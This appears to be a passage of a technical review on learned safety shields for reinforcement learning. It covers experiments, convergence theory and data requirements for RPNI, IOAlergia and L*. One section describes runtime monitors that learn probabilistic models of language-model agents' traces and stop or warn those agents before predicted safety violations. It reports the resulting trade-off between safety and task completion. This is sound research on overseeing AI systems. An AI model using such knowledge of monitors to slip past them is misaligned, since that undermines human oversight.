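| Robot on a pavement | 13 | 107 | 94 |
| Racing game | 128 | 209 | 81 |

The largest increase in time was about two and a half hours, for the self-driving car. Waga and colleagues consider this acceptable for many uses, such as training a controller overnight. They attribute the extra time mainly to computing the set of safe actions. RPNI's search for states to merge also adds time, so their shield was usually slower than cautious reinforcement learning, which merges no states. Their shield was faster in the racing game.

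The added time doesn't depend much on how long the simulation takes. The racing game already needs two hours without a shield, so the shield makes training only 1.6 times as long. In the grid with two robots, training takes about 26 times as long because the simulation is so fast. Anyone who only wants a good policy from a fast, harmless simulator would do better without the shield. On a real machine, a crash may be far worse than an hour of computing, but the shield has to respond before each move. The self-driving car's shield added an average of 46 milliseconds per training step. That average doesn't separate out the time spent rebuilding the model, which a real car could do while parked.

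## Do learned shields prevent violations in experiments?

In two 2022 studies that tested shields built by automata learning, shielded agents generally had fewer accidents, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. Waga and colleagues measured reductions from 12% to more than 99%, and Tappler and colleagues found a clear benefit in some grid worlds and almost none in others.

### Accidents in seven environments

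Waga and colleagues trained agents with no shield, with their learned shield and with an earlier method called safe padding. They ran each combination 30 times. Training lasted between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, depending on the environment. The table gives the average number of training episodes with an accident or other undesired behaviour.

| Environment | No shield | Safe padding | Learned shield | Reduction by the learned shield |
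|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 91% |
| Grid with two robots | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 20% |
| CliffWalk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | 68% |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | 99.6% |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 12% |
| Robot on a pavement | 374 | 428 | 273 | 27% |
| Racing game | 180 | 141 | 42 | 77% |

The learned shield had the lowest average in every environment. In six of them, the reduction was too large to plausibly be due to chance. The exception was the robot on the pavement, where results varied so much between runs that the difference of 100 episodes had a standard error of about 91.

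Some shielded agents still had many accidents. In the grid with two robots, the agent has to reach a goal without touching the walls or the other robot, which moves at random. Unshielded agents had an undesired episode about every 14 steps, and shielded agents about every 18. The self-driving car's episodes end when it hits a wall or after 45 steps. The shielded car crashed 5,662 times in 200,000 steps, so more than half of its episodes must have ended in a crash.

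The taxi, which had the largest reduction, carries a passenger across a small grid with internal walls. Each time it hits a wall, it becomes more likely to break down at the next hit. Waga and colleagues counted only the episodes with a breakdown, but their shield treats any contact with a wall as a violation, so it can learn where the walls are from hits that don't cause a breakdown. Similarly, in the racing game they counted the episodes in which the car left the road and kept spinning, while the shield tries to keep the car from staying off the road for several steps in a row. These early warnings, which an agent that falls into a pit doesn't get, probably explain part of the success in both environments.

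Shielded agents fail less often, so their episodes tend to last longer and fewer of them fit into the fixed number of training steps. The share of episodes with an accident therefore probably fell by less than the table suggests.

### Why safe padding did so little

Cautious reinforcement learning, which Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening published in 2020, treats each observation as a state. Its shield, called safe padding, keeps the agent at a distance from places where an action might cause an accident. In these experiments, safe padding clearly helped only the taxi.

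Waga and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that under safe padding, a state counts as safe only if every action from it leads to another safe state. A tile beside a cliff therefore counts as unsafe, even if the agent could walk away from the edge. Often no available action qualifies as safe, and the agent then explores as if it had no protection.

The second reason is that safe padding doesn't merge states, so an accident in one place doesn't help it avoid accidents in similar places. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of merging. Safe padding used the agent's own observations, which in the racing game are whole camera images, while the learned shield used hand-written summaries with only a few possible values. Giving safe padding the same summaries would have shown how much of the advantage came from RPNI and how much from the summaries.

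### How good were the trained agents?

Waga and colleagues also tested the agents every 10,000 steps. From each run, they selected the version with the highest average reward and evaluated it over 30 episodes. The safe rate is the share of those episodes without undesired behaviour.

| Environment | Reward, no shield | Reward, learned shield | Safe rate, no shield | Safe rate, learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
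| Water tank | 918.9 | 921.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid with two robots | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CliffWalk | −69.1 | −65.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | −147.6 | −92.9 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Self-driving car | 28.8 | 29.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot on a pavement | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Racing game | 375.5 | 622.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They conclude that the shield usually improves the trained agent, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about accidents. Average rewards rose in five environments, but only the racing game's gain is more than twice its standard error. The losses in the grid with two robots and on the pavement are each about twice their standard error, so accepting the smaller gains as real means accepting these losses too. The taxi still benefited in another way, since its safe rate rose to 1.00 and its rewards varied far less between runs.

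Waga and colleagues think the losses come from merging. If RPNI treats a harmless place as a dangerous one, the shield blocks moves the agent needs. This seems especially likely in the grid with two robots, where the shield observes only whether the robot has just hit a wall or the other robot, so the learner has to work out both robots' positions from their past moves.

### Twenty-four slippery grid worlds

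Waga and colleagues removed most of the randomness from their environments. For example, the racing course was the same in every episode. A sequence of actions that once caused a spin would therefore do so again, which made the danger much easier to learn than if the same actions only sometimes caused a spin.

Tappler and colleagues kept the randomness in their environments, designing three kinds of slippery grid world in eight sizes each. They repeated every experiment 30 times with and without a shield. Training consisted of 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, and the shield used λ = 0.95 and a horizon of two steps. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit, and either event ended the episode. It also lost half a point for each step, and some worlds had intermediate goals worth 20 points. After every round, they switched off the agent's random exploration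 and measured its average reward over 1,000 test episodes, leaving the shield on for agents that had one.

In the "zigzag" worlds, the direct route to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits, but the agent can avoid them by taking a longer, winding route. Shields made almost no difference in the three smallest worlds but helped in the other five. In the fourth-smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the two largest, unshielded agents didn't reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes.

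At first, both kinds of agent scored about −100 on average, which means they fell into a pit almost every time. The shielded agents therefore went through several rounds of relearning before their shields were good enough to help them across.

Shielded agents also took longer to reach the goal more consistently after first finding it. In the fourth-smallest zigzag world, this took them about 3,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 for unshielded agents. Their results also varied more between runs. In the largest zigzag world, the number of falls still differed widely between shielded runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some learned models left out important dangers, but did not investigate further.

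The "walls" worlds gave the best results. Shields again made little difference in the three smallest worlds. In the largest, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not do so after 30,000. The results also varied less than in the zigzag worlds. The slippery tiles are farther from the best route, so the shield can work well even if the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong.

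In the "slippery shortcuts" worlds, shields made almost no difference at any size to rewards or to the number of falls. Crossing the slippery tiles saves time, and the risk of slipping decreases with distance from the pits. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the best routes are far enough from the pits for reinforcement learning to find them without a shield.

The shields may have helped mainly by letting agents discover the goal. A fall ends the episode, so an agent that keeps falling never receives the 100 points for reaching the far side. Tappler and colleagues expect learned shields to be useful in other environments where rewards are rare and accidents keep the agent from reaching them. They also argue that faster learning itself reduces accidents, because the best policies in their test environments almost never lead to a fall.

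### How close do learned shields come to a perfect one?

Neither 2022 study included a shield computed from the true model, so it is unclear whether the learned shields in the slippery shortcuts were poor or whether even a perfect shield would have made no difference. It is also unclear whether 5,623 undesired episodes in the grid with two robots is close to the best a shield could do.

Tappler and colleagues also didn't test a simpler shield with one state per observation. Their observations already include the directions of neighbouring pits, so such a shield might have prevented many of the same falls without IOAlergia. Both studies used fairly small environments, at least as the shields observed them.

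Nobody seems to have published a replication of either study. Newer experiments compare learned shields with one computed from the true model, but they give the learner the states in advance. The learner then has to learn only the probabilities, which is an easier problem.

Brorholt and colleagues ran experiments in five such environments, repeating each set-up 100 times. Their shield normally allowed an action if the risk over the next 100 steps, calculated from cautious probability estimates, was at most 5%. In most environments, agents with this shield had about as many accidents during training as agents with a shield based on the true model.

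The remaining difference was mainly in the rewards. In a world called "gravity", the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well, which may pull it in. These are the results of the final policies:

| Shield | Average reward | Episodes ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| From the true model | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| From learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

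The learned shield was as safe as the shield built from the true model, but the agent collected less than half as much reward with it. Uncertainty about the probabilities made the learned shield block high-reward actions that it could safely have allowed.

Caution can also make an agent less safe. In another of their worlds, an aircraft has to avoid a second plane that changes altitude at random. The agent finds an imperfect route early and collects most of its data there. Less explored routes then look riskier because their estimates are more uncertain, so the shield keeps the agent on the imperfect one. To reduce this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action in 5% of its steps, even if the shield would have blocked it.

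They also varied how often the program updates the shield. In one world, an ant has to walk around a predator and may slip towards it. With updates every 250 episodes, 9.7% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, compared with 4.5% with updates every 1,000. In the gravity world, frequent updates were safer. No final policy crashed with updates every 250 episodes, but 8.2% of episodes ended in a crash with updates every 2,000. Tappler and colleagues updated their shields every 1,000 episodes, and these results suggest that updating more often would not necessarily have helped.

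The horizon can matter even more. In a world called "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. The shield did not reduce the 40.1% accident rate with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, but reduced it to zero with a horizon of 100. A horizon of two steps was enough to help in some of the 2022 grid worlds because the pits are right next to the tiles where the agent can slip.

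Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields that treat estimated probabilities as exact with shields designed for the worst case. They tested both in two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a PAC-MAN game. Shields that treated the probabilities as exact often missed the required level of safety when there were few or moderately many samples. The worst-case shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward, and these shields sometimes could not be constructed from very few samples. The comparison used only three training runs and 15 test episodes per evaluation, so small differences mean little. The results still suggest a weakness in Tappler and colleagues' shields, which also treat the probabilities in IOAlergia's models as exact.

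### Models of language-model agents

Some researchers have applied related ideas to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model decides what to do next and acts through software tools or a simulated body. The researchers learn a probabilistic model from the agent's traces and use it to predict safety violations.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns an MDP while the agent works and checks it with Storm, the model checker that Tempest extends. In a demonstration with RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, the monitor estimates the chance of a successful fix and how many more steps the agent will need. A very high step estimate might mean that the agent is stuck in a loop. The paper shows that the approach can be implemented but doesn't measure whether it prevents violations. Developers also have to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani,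 Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the states automatically from traces.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) did measure violations in *ProbGuard*, using an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The agent performed simulated household tasks, some of which could become dangerous, for example if it left the kitchen for too long while the stove was on. Each state is a list of answers to hand-written yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and the method does not use state merging.

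From 30 traces per task, the program learns a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next but contains no actions. If the traces contain $n_i$ visits to state i, of which $n_{ij}$ led directly to state j, the estimated probability is

$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of next states that the developers consider possible. The added 1 means that an accident the traces don't contain still gets some probability. For example, after 30 safe visits to a state with two possible successors, one of them unsafe, the estimated risk is 1/32, or about 3%.

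The monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. It can't recommend a safer action because the model doesn't distinguish between actions.

| Monitoring | Unsafe episodes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
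| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor that stops the agent cut unsafe episodes by 94%, but it also cut completed tasks by 82%. Stopping the agent at random would reduce both by about equal proportions, so the monitor's predictions are better than chance.

Warnings balance safety and task completion better, with 65% fewer unsafe episodes and 20% fewer completed tasks. However, Wang and colleagues don't report results for an agent given only a general safety reminder, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the learned model.

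The monitor was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, it predicted every traffic violation or collision before it happened. With θ = 0.3, the earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, and the monitor raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives. But in three of the scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of these only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the monitor's computing time of about 0.1 seconds. With θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

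## Does the learned model converge to the true environment?

The learned model converges to the true environment if the learner gets unlimited data on every action in every state. RPNI, IOAlergia and the sampling version of L* each have a convergence theorem that requires such data. A shield blocks some actions by design, so a learner that gets its traces from a shielded agent lacks data on those actions. It can therefore converge to a wrong model and never correct it.

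### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold defined the usual standard of success for such learners in 1967, in a study of how to learn a grammar from example sentences. The learner receives examples one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. It identifies the true grammar in the limit if, from some point on, it always guesses the same correct grammar.

A learner usually can't determine from its data whether it has converged. Suppose a lamp has stayed lit through 1,000 presses of a button. This record fits a one-state machine in which the lamp always stays lit, but it also fits a 1,001-state machine in which the lamp goes out on press 1,001. A learner that always picks the smallest machine consistent with its data would eventually identify either one, but until press 1,001 it would output the one-state machine in both cases. If the lamp going out represented an accident, an engineer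 could not use the convergence theorem to determine whether the accident was still to come. Determining when the learner will have converged requires a further assumption, such as a limit on the number of states.

Convergence is defined slightly more loosely for MDPs. From some sample size on, the learned states and transitions are exactly right, while the estimated probabilities only get closer to the true ones. The theorems guarantee this with probability one rather than in every case, because an endless run of unrepresentative samples is possible but has probability zero.

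### A characteristic set for RPNI

RPNI outputs the correct machine once its data contain a characteristic set. The cliff from the earlier example can serve as an illustration if the upper row has no end and a fall puts the agent back at the start. The environment is then a Mealy machine with two states:

| State | "up" | "right" |
|---|---|---|
| lower row (start) | safe, leads to the upper row | fall, leads back to the start |
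| upper row | safe, stays in the upper row | safe, stays in the upper row |

Three traces are enough to learn it:

- right gets "fall"
- up, right, right gets "safe" three times
- up, up, right gets "safe" three times

RPNI first compares the node after "right" with the root, which is the start state. Nothing contradicts merging them, so in the model the agent correctly returns to the start after a fall. The node after "up" can't be the start, because "right" was safe there and caused a fall at the start, so it becomes the second state. The nodes after "up, right" and "up, up" can't merge with the start for the same reason, and merge with the second state instead. If the last trace had stopped after "up, up", RPNI could have merged that node with the start, and the model would have predicted a fall in the upper row.

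A sufficient set of traces can be built in the same way for any finite Mealy machine. The set contains a shortest action sequence to each state, extended by every action so that every transition appears. Each transition is followed by continuations that distinguish the state it leads to from the other states. RPNI works outwards from the root, so each decision builds on earlier merges. If those were correct, the traces can't contradict another correct merge, because they all come from one machine. RPNI rejects a wrong merge because two traces in the set contradict it. Adding more traces from the same environment doesn't stop RPNI from learning the correct machine.

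Checking whether the data contain a characteristic set requires already knowing the machine. However, an agent that picks its actions at random will eventually record such a set if its episodes are long enough.

Waga and colleagues cite this guarantee for the original RPNI, but their shield uses a variant that merges two nodes only if they share a continuation longer than MinDepth. With MinDepth set to 1, the variant would merge no nodes from the three traces above and would output a machine with seven states, so it would need longer traces to reach the same result.

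### IOAlergia and its shrinking significance level

Mao and colleagues (2016) prove that, in the large-sample limit, IOAlergia finds the correct states and transitions of a deterministic labelled MDP, and the learned probabilities converge to the true ones. Their proof places separate conditions on the merging procedure, the statistical test and how the traces are generated.

The traces have to be independent samples, and the rule that picks the actions has to be fair, meaning it gives every action a positive probability in every state. When Tappler and colleagues ran IOAlergia for comparison with L*, they met these conditions by picking each action uniformly at random. They also drew the length of each trace at random, so that any length was possible.

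The condition on the test concerns α, which limits how often the algorithm separates two nodes that represent the same state. With more data there are more nodes to compare, so a fixed α allows more and more of these errors. The remedy is to make α depend on the number of traces n:

$$\alpha_n=\frac{1}{n^r},\qquad r>2$$

The number of different tests grows at most in proportion to n, and each goes wrong in this way with probability at most 2α, so the chance of any such error at sample size n is at most a constant times $n\alpha_n$. For r > 2, these chances have a finite sum over all sample sizes. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, such errors then occur at only finitely many sample sizes, so from some point on the algorithm makes no more wrong splits.

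The learner must also eventually stop merging states that differ. A smaller α widens the Hoeffding bound, but only through the square root of a logarithm, and the growing samples narrow it faster. Eventually the bound is small enough for the test to detect the smallest real difference between two states. If α shrank exponentially with the sample size, the two effects would cancel out and the test might never separate similar states.

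The guarantee delays learning. If the pit world's data kept the same proportions as before, the learner would separate the two ledges after about 3,100 episodes with a fixed α of 0.05, but only after about 26,500 with α = 1/n³.

Researchers often choose settings that the theorem does not cover. In experiments with a slot machine, Mao and colleagues tried a fixed value of 0.5 and a value of 10,000/N, where N is the number of symbols in the data. The second value shrinks as N grows, but too slowly for the sum above to be finite. With 10,000/N, the learned models had fewer states than the true one until the largest samples, while with 0.5 they soon had somewhat more. The fixed value also gave slightly more accurate probabilities on the smaller samples. Mao and colleagues explain that a model with too many states can still behave exactly like the true one, but a model with too few usually can't.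 This is a reason to prefer splitting states too often over merging them too often when learning a model for a shield, even if the model then never reaches the correct number of states.

When the learned model converges, the safety values also converge, because for a fixed horizon they depend continuously on the transition probabilities. The shield's decision about each action then eventually stops changing, unless the action's true safety value is exactly at the threshold, in which case the decision could keep changing forever.

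### L* with random tests

For the sampling version of L*, Tappler and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to one that is isomorphic to the smallest correct MDP, meaning identical except for the names of the states. They use the same schedule for α, and the proof has three steps:

1. The Hoeffding tests eventually agree with an exact comparison of the probabilities. From then on, the observation table groups its rows as it would if the teacher knew all the probabilities.
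2. If the hypothesis still has too few states, some action sequence of limited length exposes the error. There are finitely many such sequences, and random testing produces each of them with positive probability, so the learner eventually finds a counterexample. Each genuine counterexample adds at least one state, so this can happen only finitely often.
3. Once the states and transitions are correct, the law of large numbers takes care of the probabilities.

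The theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm. In the proof, all test actions are random, but in the experiments three quarters of them steered the system towards a chosen state. The proof also lets the learner treat a cell as complete after a single observation, although Tappler and colleagues note the argument extends to other small thresholds. They kept α fixed at 0.05 in the experiments because L* performed better that way.

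"Eventually" in the second step can mean a very long time. In the coin-flipping protocol, a complete run takes at least 14 actions, and a purely random test would try any particular sequence of 14 actions with a probability of at most about 1.5 in a million. The theorem still applies because that probability is positive.

### What a shield does to the data

A shielded agent takes blocked actions with probability zero, so it can't satisfy the fairness condition. Tappler and colleagues write that each new model in their shielded training comes closer to the real environment, but they give no convergence theorem for the loop of learning and shielding.

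The problem can arise even if the learner has identified all the states correctly. Suppose the model of the pit world has the correct five states, the estimate for slow crossings is accurate, and the agent has crossed fast from tile A ten times. The true risk of a fall is 5%, so a correct shield would allow "fast" there. But there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten crossings ended in a fall. In that case, the estimated safety value is at most 0.90, which is below the threshold of 0.931, so the shield blocks the action. The agent then makes no more fast crossings from A, and the estimate never improves.

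If the estimated risk of an action is too low, the shield allows the action and the agent eventually falls, which corrects the estimate. The remaining errors therefore tend to make the shield too cautious.

Merging can have the same effect. Suppose the agent had mostly gone right instead of left, and had crossed fast 950 times from B, falling 238 times, and 50 times from A, falling 3 times. With α = 0.05, IOAlergia would merge the tiles and estimate a 24% risk for both, so the shield would block "fast" everywhere. The agent would then only cross slowly, which carries the same 2% risk on both tiles, so no later trace could separate them.

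The theorem requires α to shrink, which makes matters worse because the test then needs more evidence, while the evidence about a blocked action stops growing. With α = 1/n³, separating two ledges whose risks differ by 0.20 takes at least 440 fast crossings from B after 100,000 episodes, and at least 613 after 10 million. A learner that had separated them with 500 crossings would later merge them. If most of the data came from A, the shield would then let the agent cross fast from B, and the falls would resume until the data were sufficient again. A fixed α avoids this later merge, but the convergence theorem does not cover a fixed α.

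Exploration also has to continue forever, even among the allowed actions. In Tappler and colleagues' experiments, the agent initially makes 40% of its choices at random, and this share is multiplied by 0.9999 after every episode. At that rate, the agent would pick the first action of an episode at random only about 4,000 times, however long it trained, and about 3,800 of those times would be in the first 30,000 episodes. Any later exploration would depend on changes in the agent's reward estimates.

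Letting the agent occasionally override the shield, as Brorholt and colleagues do in 5% of steps, would give every action a positive probability again, but the accidents would never stop. If half of the overrides at B were fast crossings, the agent would cross fast in 2.5% of its steps at B and fall in a quarter of those crossings, even after learning the model perfectly.

### Safety in the limit

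Waga and colleagues acknowledge that their shield may keep a characteristic set out of the data forever, but they say a shield doesn't need the whole model. They argue that if the agent eventually tries every allowed action and its episodes are long enough to cover all the states, the data will eventually contain a characteristic set for the part of the environment that the shield lets the agent reach. A shield built from those data blocks every unsafe action, so training is safe in the limit.

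The condition on episode length should be read as requiring episodes long enough to reach a state, take an action there and then find out where that action led. In the two-state cliff world, one action is enough to reach the upper row, but the characteristic set contains traces of three actions. The argument also assumes that the shield eventually stops changing, since otherwise there is no fixed set of allowed actions to explore.

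With those additions, the argument for safety is plausible. If an allowed action can cause an accident, the agent will eventually try it and have the accident, and RPNI's next model must be consistent with that trace. But the argument does not show that the model is correct or that the agent can do anything useful.

In the cliff world, the learned model can differ greatly from the true environment. Suppose the agent moves right and falls in its first episode, then moves up eight times in its second before the program rebuilds the shield. The start and the node after the first "up" now share a continuation of seven safe moves up. That exceeds MinDepth, which is never more than 5, so even Waga and colleagues' cautious variant merges them. The model has a single state in which "right" causes a fall, and the shield blocks "right" everywhere.

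This situation meets both of Waga and colleagues' conditions. The only allowed action is "up", and the agent tries it in every episode. It never falls again, and it never moves along the upper row either. Its episodes now run to their maximum length, so the average length rises and MinDepth drops towards 0, which makes the wrong merge even easier to accept.

The variant makes this trap unlikely. If the agent picked randomly between the two actions wherever the shield allowed both, it would make those eight moves up once in 128 attempts on average. With the original RPNI, a single move up would be enough to cause it.

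Such a wrong merge is permanent only if every sequence of allowed actions has the same results in both places. If the upper row had a wall that the agent could bump into by moving up, for example, a trace with a bump would contradict the merge. RPNI would then separate the rows, and the shield would allow "right" in the upper row again because it would have no recorded outcome there.

The choice of observations therefore matters for convergence too. If the shield observes little besides accidents, it can tell places apart almost only by accidents, which it is meant to prevent. Permanent traps can't have been common in CliffWalk, where shielded agents did slightly better than unshielded ones, but they may have contributed to the lower rewards in the grid with two robots. Waga and colleagues did not measure how many of the blocked actions were safe.

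### A finite model to converge to

All of these theorems assume that a finite model exists over the chosen observations. The model must be a Mealy machine for RPNI and a deterministic labelled MDP for IOAlergia and L*.

The slippery grid worlds can violate this condition when the observation function hides the coordinates. IOAlergia's theorem therefore doesn't apply to some of the worlds in which Tappler and colleagues tested their shields, even if the agent explored without a shield. If there are infinitely many possible beliefs about the agent's position, the learned model could keep growing as more data is collected.

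A cap on episode length always makes a deterministic environment finite, but the resulting model can be far too large to learn. Waga and colleagues' simulated car has three actions and at most 45 steps per episode, which allows about 3 × 10²¹ action sequences. If few of these sequences led to equivalent situations, the correct model would be almost as large as the tree of all histories, and RPNI would have little to merge.

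## How much data does the learned model need?

A learner can detect an obvious danger from fewer than ten tries of an action, but measuring a small one can take tens of thousands. The convergence theorems don't give these numbers because they only describe what happens with unlimited data.

The learner needs data to reach each state, tell it apart from states that look the same, and estimate the probabilities of what follows each action there. In this section, a "try" is one instance of the agent taking a given action in a given state.

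### Telling two states apart

IOAlergia separates two nodes if the frequencies of some observation differ by at least the Hoeffding bound. If the agent has tried the action n times at each node, a true gap of d between the two probabilities exceeds the bound once

$$n>\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{d^2}$$

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of tries. At this sample size, the learner still misses the difference about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to be smaller than the true gap as larger. In their convergence proof for L*, Tappler and colleagues require the gap to be more than twice the bound, which quadruples n. The test then detects the difference with probability at least (1 − α)², or about 90% for α = 0.05.

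| True gap | Tries per state, gap equal to the bound | Tries per state, at least 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 185 | 740 |
| 0.05 | 2,950 | 11,800 |
| 0.01 | 74,000 | 295,000 |

The last column is a worst-case guarantee. For two ledges with risks of 5% and 25%, about 310 fast crossings from each would already give a 95% chance of detecting the difference. The choice of α matters much less than the size of the gap. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 only lowers the 185 in the first row to 116.

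If the agent has almost unlimited data on one state, it needs only a quarter as many tries in the other, or 47 instead of 185.

The version of L* for MDPs can also tell two well-tested states apart when only one of them has shown a particular outcome. Suppose fast crossings never end in a fall on one ledge and do so 1% of the time on another. The Hoeffding test needs about 74,000 crossings from each ledge before the gap even reaches the bound. But 299 crossings from the second ledge give a 95% chance of at least one fall, and one fall is enough for L* to separate the two ledges.

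This shortcut works only if one of the risks is zero. If the risks are 1% and 2%, both ledges eventually produce falls, and L* needs the Hoeffding test again. A standard test for comparing two proportions accounts for the lower variance of rare events. At the 5% significance level, it would detect this difference with 95% probability after about 3,800 crossings of each ledge.

### Estimating the probabilities

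Once the learner has the right states, it must try each action in each state often enough to estimate the transition probabilities. The number of tries comes from the same formula that determined the number of test runs in ProbBBC, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. To keep the chance of an error larger than ε = 0.01 to at most δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 18,450 tries for each state and action. For ε = 0.05 and the same δ, it needs 738.

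A model contains many such estimates, and each has its own chance of being wrong. A model with 35 states and four actions has 140 state-action pairs. For all 140 estimated risks to be within 0.01 of their true values at once, with 95% probability, the formula requires about 43,000 tries of each pair, or six million in total.

These numbers are also higher than necessary for rare events. If the true risk is 2%, about 750 tries put the estimate within one percentage point 95% of the time. However, one percentage point is half of that risk, and estimating it to within a tenth of its size takes about 18,800 tries.

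### Reaching the state

If each episode includes the required try with probability q, collecting n tries takes about n/q episodes. In the pit world, the agent went right in 5% of episodes and crossed fast in half of those, so q is 0.025 for a fast crossing from the icy ledge. Collecting 18,450 of these crossings would take about 738,000 episodes, and the agent would fall from that ledge about 4,600 times.

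The problem is much worse for states that take many moves to reach. Suppose only one sequence of ten moves leads to a certain state, and the agent chooses randomly among four actions. It reaches the state and then takes a given action there in about one episode in 4.2 million, so trying that action there 185 times would take about 776 million episodes. An agent that has learned the route needs far fewer, and so does an active learner that steers towards the state.

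Steering doesn't help much if reaching the state depends on chance. In the coin-flipping protocol of Tappler and colleagues, even the policy most likely to make the processes finish within 40 steps without agreeing succeeds with probability 0.0017. Seeing this outcome 185 times would take about 109,000 runs of that policy. L* stopped after 98,064 traces, averaging between five and six steps each, and its model left the outcome out.

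### Queries and random traces

In a deterministic environment, one try shows what an action does after a given history. The learner still has to find the histories that matter, which is much easier if it can choose its own tests.

Angluin proved in 1987 that the number of queries L* needs grows only polynomially. Let n be the number of states, k the number of actions and m the length of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so there are at most n − 1 of them, and each adds at most m rows to the upper part of the table. The table never needs more than n columns. It therefore has at most

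$$(k+1)\,\bigl(n+m(n-1)\bigr)\,n$$

cells. For the lamp box with two buttons, the limit is 156 cells, and the final table in the example had 27.

This count assumes that a teacher supplies the counterexamples. Angluin also showed how random tests can replace the teacher. Before accepting its i-th hypothesis, the learner has to check it on

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+i\ln 2\right)$$

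random sequences. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 369 sequences for the first hypothesis and about 2,700 for the 35th. If the final hypothesis passes, then with 95% probability it is wrong on at most 1% of sequences drawn in the same way. For a shield this is a weak guarantee, since the sequences that lead to accidents could all be in that 1%.

Learning from random traces alone is harder. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every finite automaton from random labelled examples, unless certain cryptographic problems, such as breaking RSA encryption, are easy. The obstacle is the computation needed to find an automaton that fits all the examples, not a lack of information in them. By a standard counting argument, about 52,500 random examples are enough to rule out, with 95% probability, every 35-state automaton with four actions that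 is wrong on more than 1% of sequences.

RPNI runs in polynomial time, which is consistent with Kearns and Valiant's result because RPNI is only certain to find the right machine if the data contain a characteristic set, and exponentially many random traces may be needed to include one. A characteristic set can still be small. For any Mealy machine with 35 states and four actions, fewer than 5,000 well-chosen traces are enough.

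### Automata with probabilities

When outcomes are random, the amount of data needed also depends on how much the states differ. Theorists call this difference distinguishability and usually write it as μ. For two states, μ is the largest difference, over all sequences, in the probability that the sequence comes next. For an automaton, μ is the smallest such value over all pairs of states. In the pit world, if the agent crosses fast half the time, the sequence "fast, pit" has probability 0.025 from tile A and 0.125 from tile B, so μ is 0.1.

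Kearns and colleagues showed in 1994 that automata that generate random sequences are hard to learn if μ can be arbitrarily small. Their proof assumes that noisy parity functions are hard to learn. Such a function reports, with some errors, whether an unknown subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning is feasible if μ is not too small. Dana Ron, Yoram Singer and Naftali Tishby gave a polynomial-time algorithm for automata without loops in 1998, and Alexander Clark and Franck Thollard extended the result to automata with loops in 2004.

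*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) extends the theory from these automata, which involve no choice of actions, to agents that choose actions. In a regular decision process, the next observation and reward can depend on the entire history, but only through the state of a finite automaton that reads the history. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with an enemy in every column. Each time the agent hits an enemy, all the enemies switch between two patterns of behaviour, so the agent has to remember which pattern is in use. The deterministic labelled MDPs that IOAlergia learns are regular decision processes without rewards.

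Ronca and De Giacomo prove a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent finds a policy within ε of the best one. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the size of the rewards, how far ahead they count, the required accuracy and three further quantities:

- 1/ρ, where the reachability ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of reaching a given state within n steps by random actions (n is again the number of states)
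- 1/μ, where μ is the distinguishability
- 1/η, where η is the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome (0.02 in the pit world)

They also prove that every algorithm must depend on all of these quantities if noisy parity functions are hard to learn. Better algorithms may need less data, but rare states, similar states and rare outcomes will still make learning hard in general.

Polynomial growth can still mean an impractical amount of data. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) describes Ronca and De Giacomo's bound as prohibitively large, but describes the bound for RegORL as near-optimal. RegORL, an algorithm designed for recorded data, comes from *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* by Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023).

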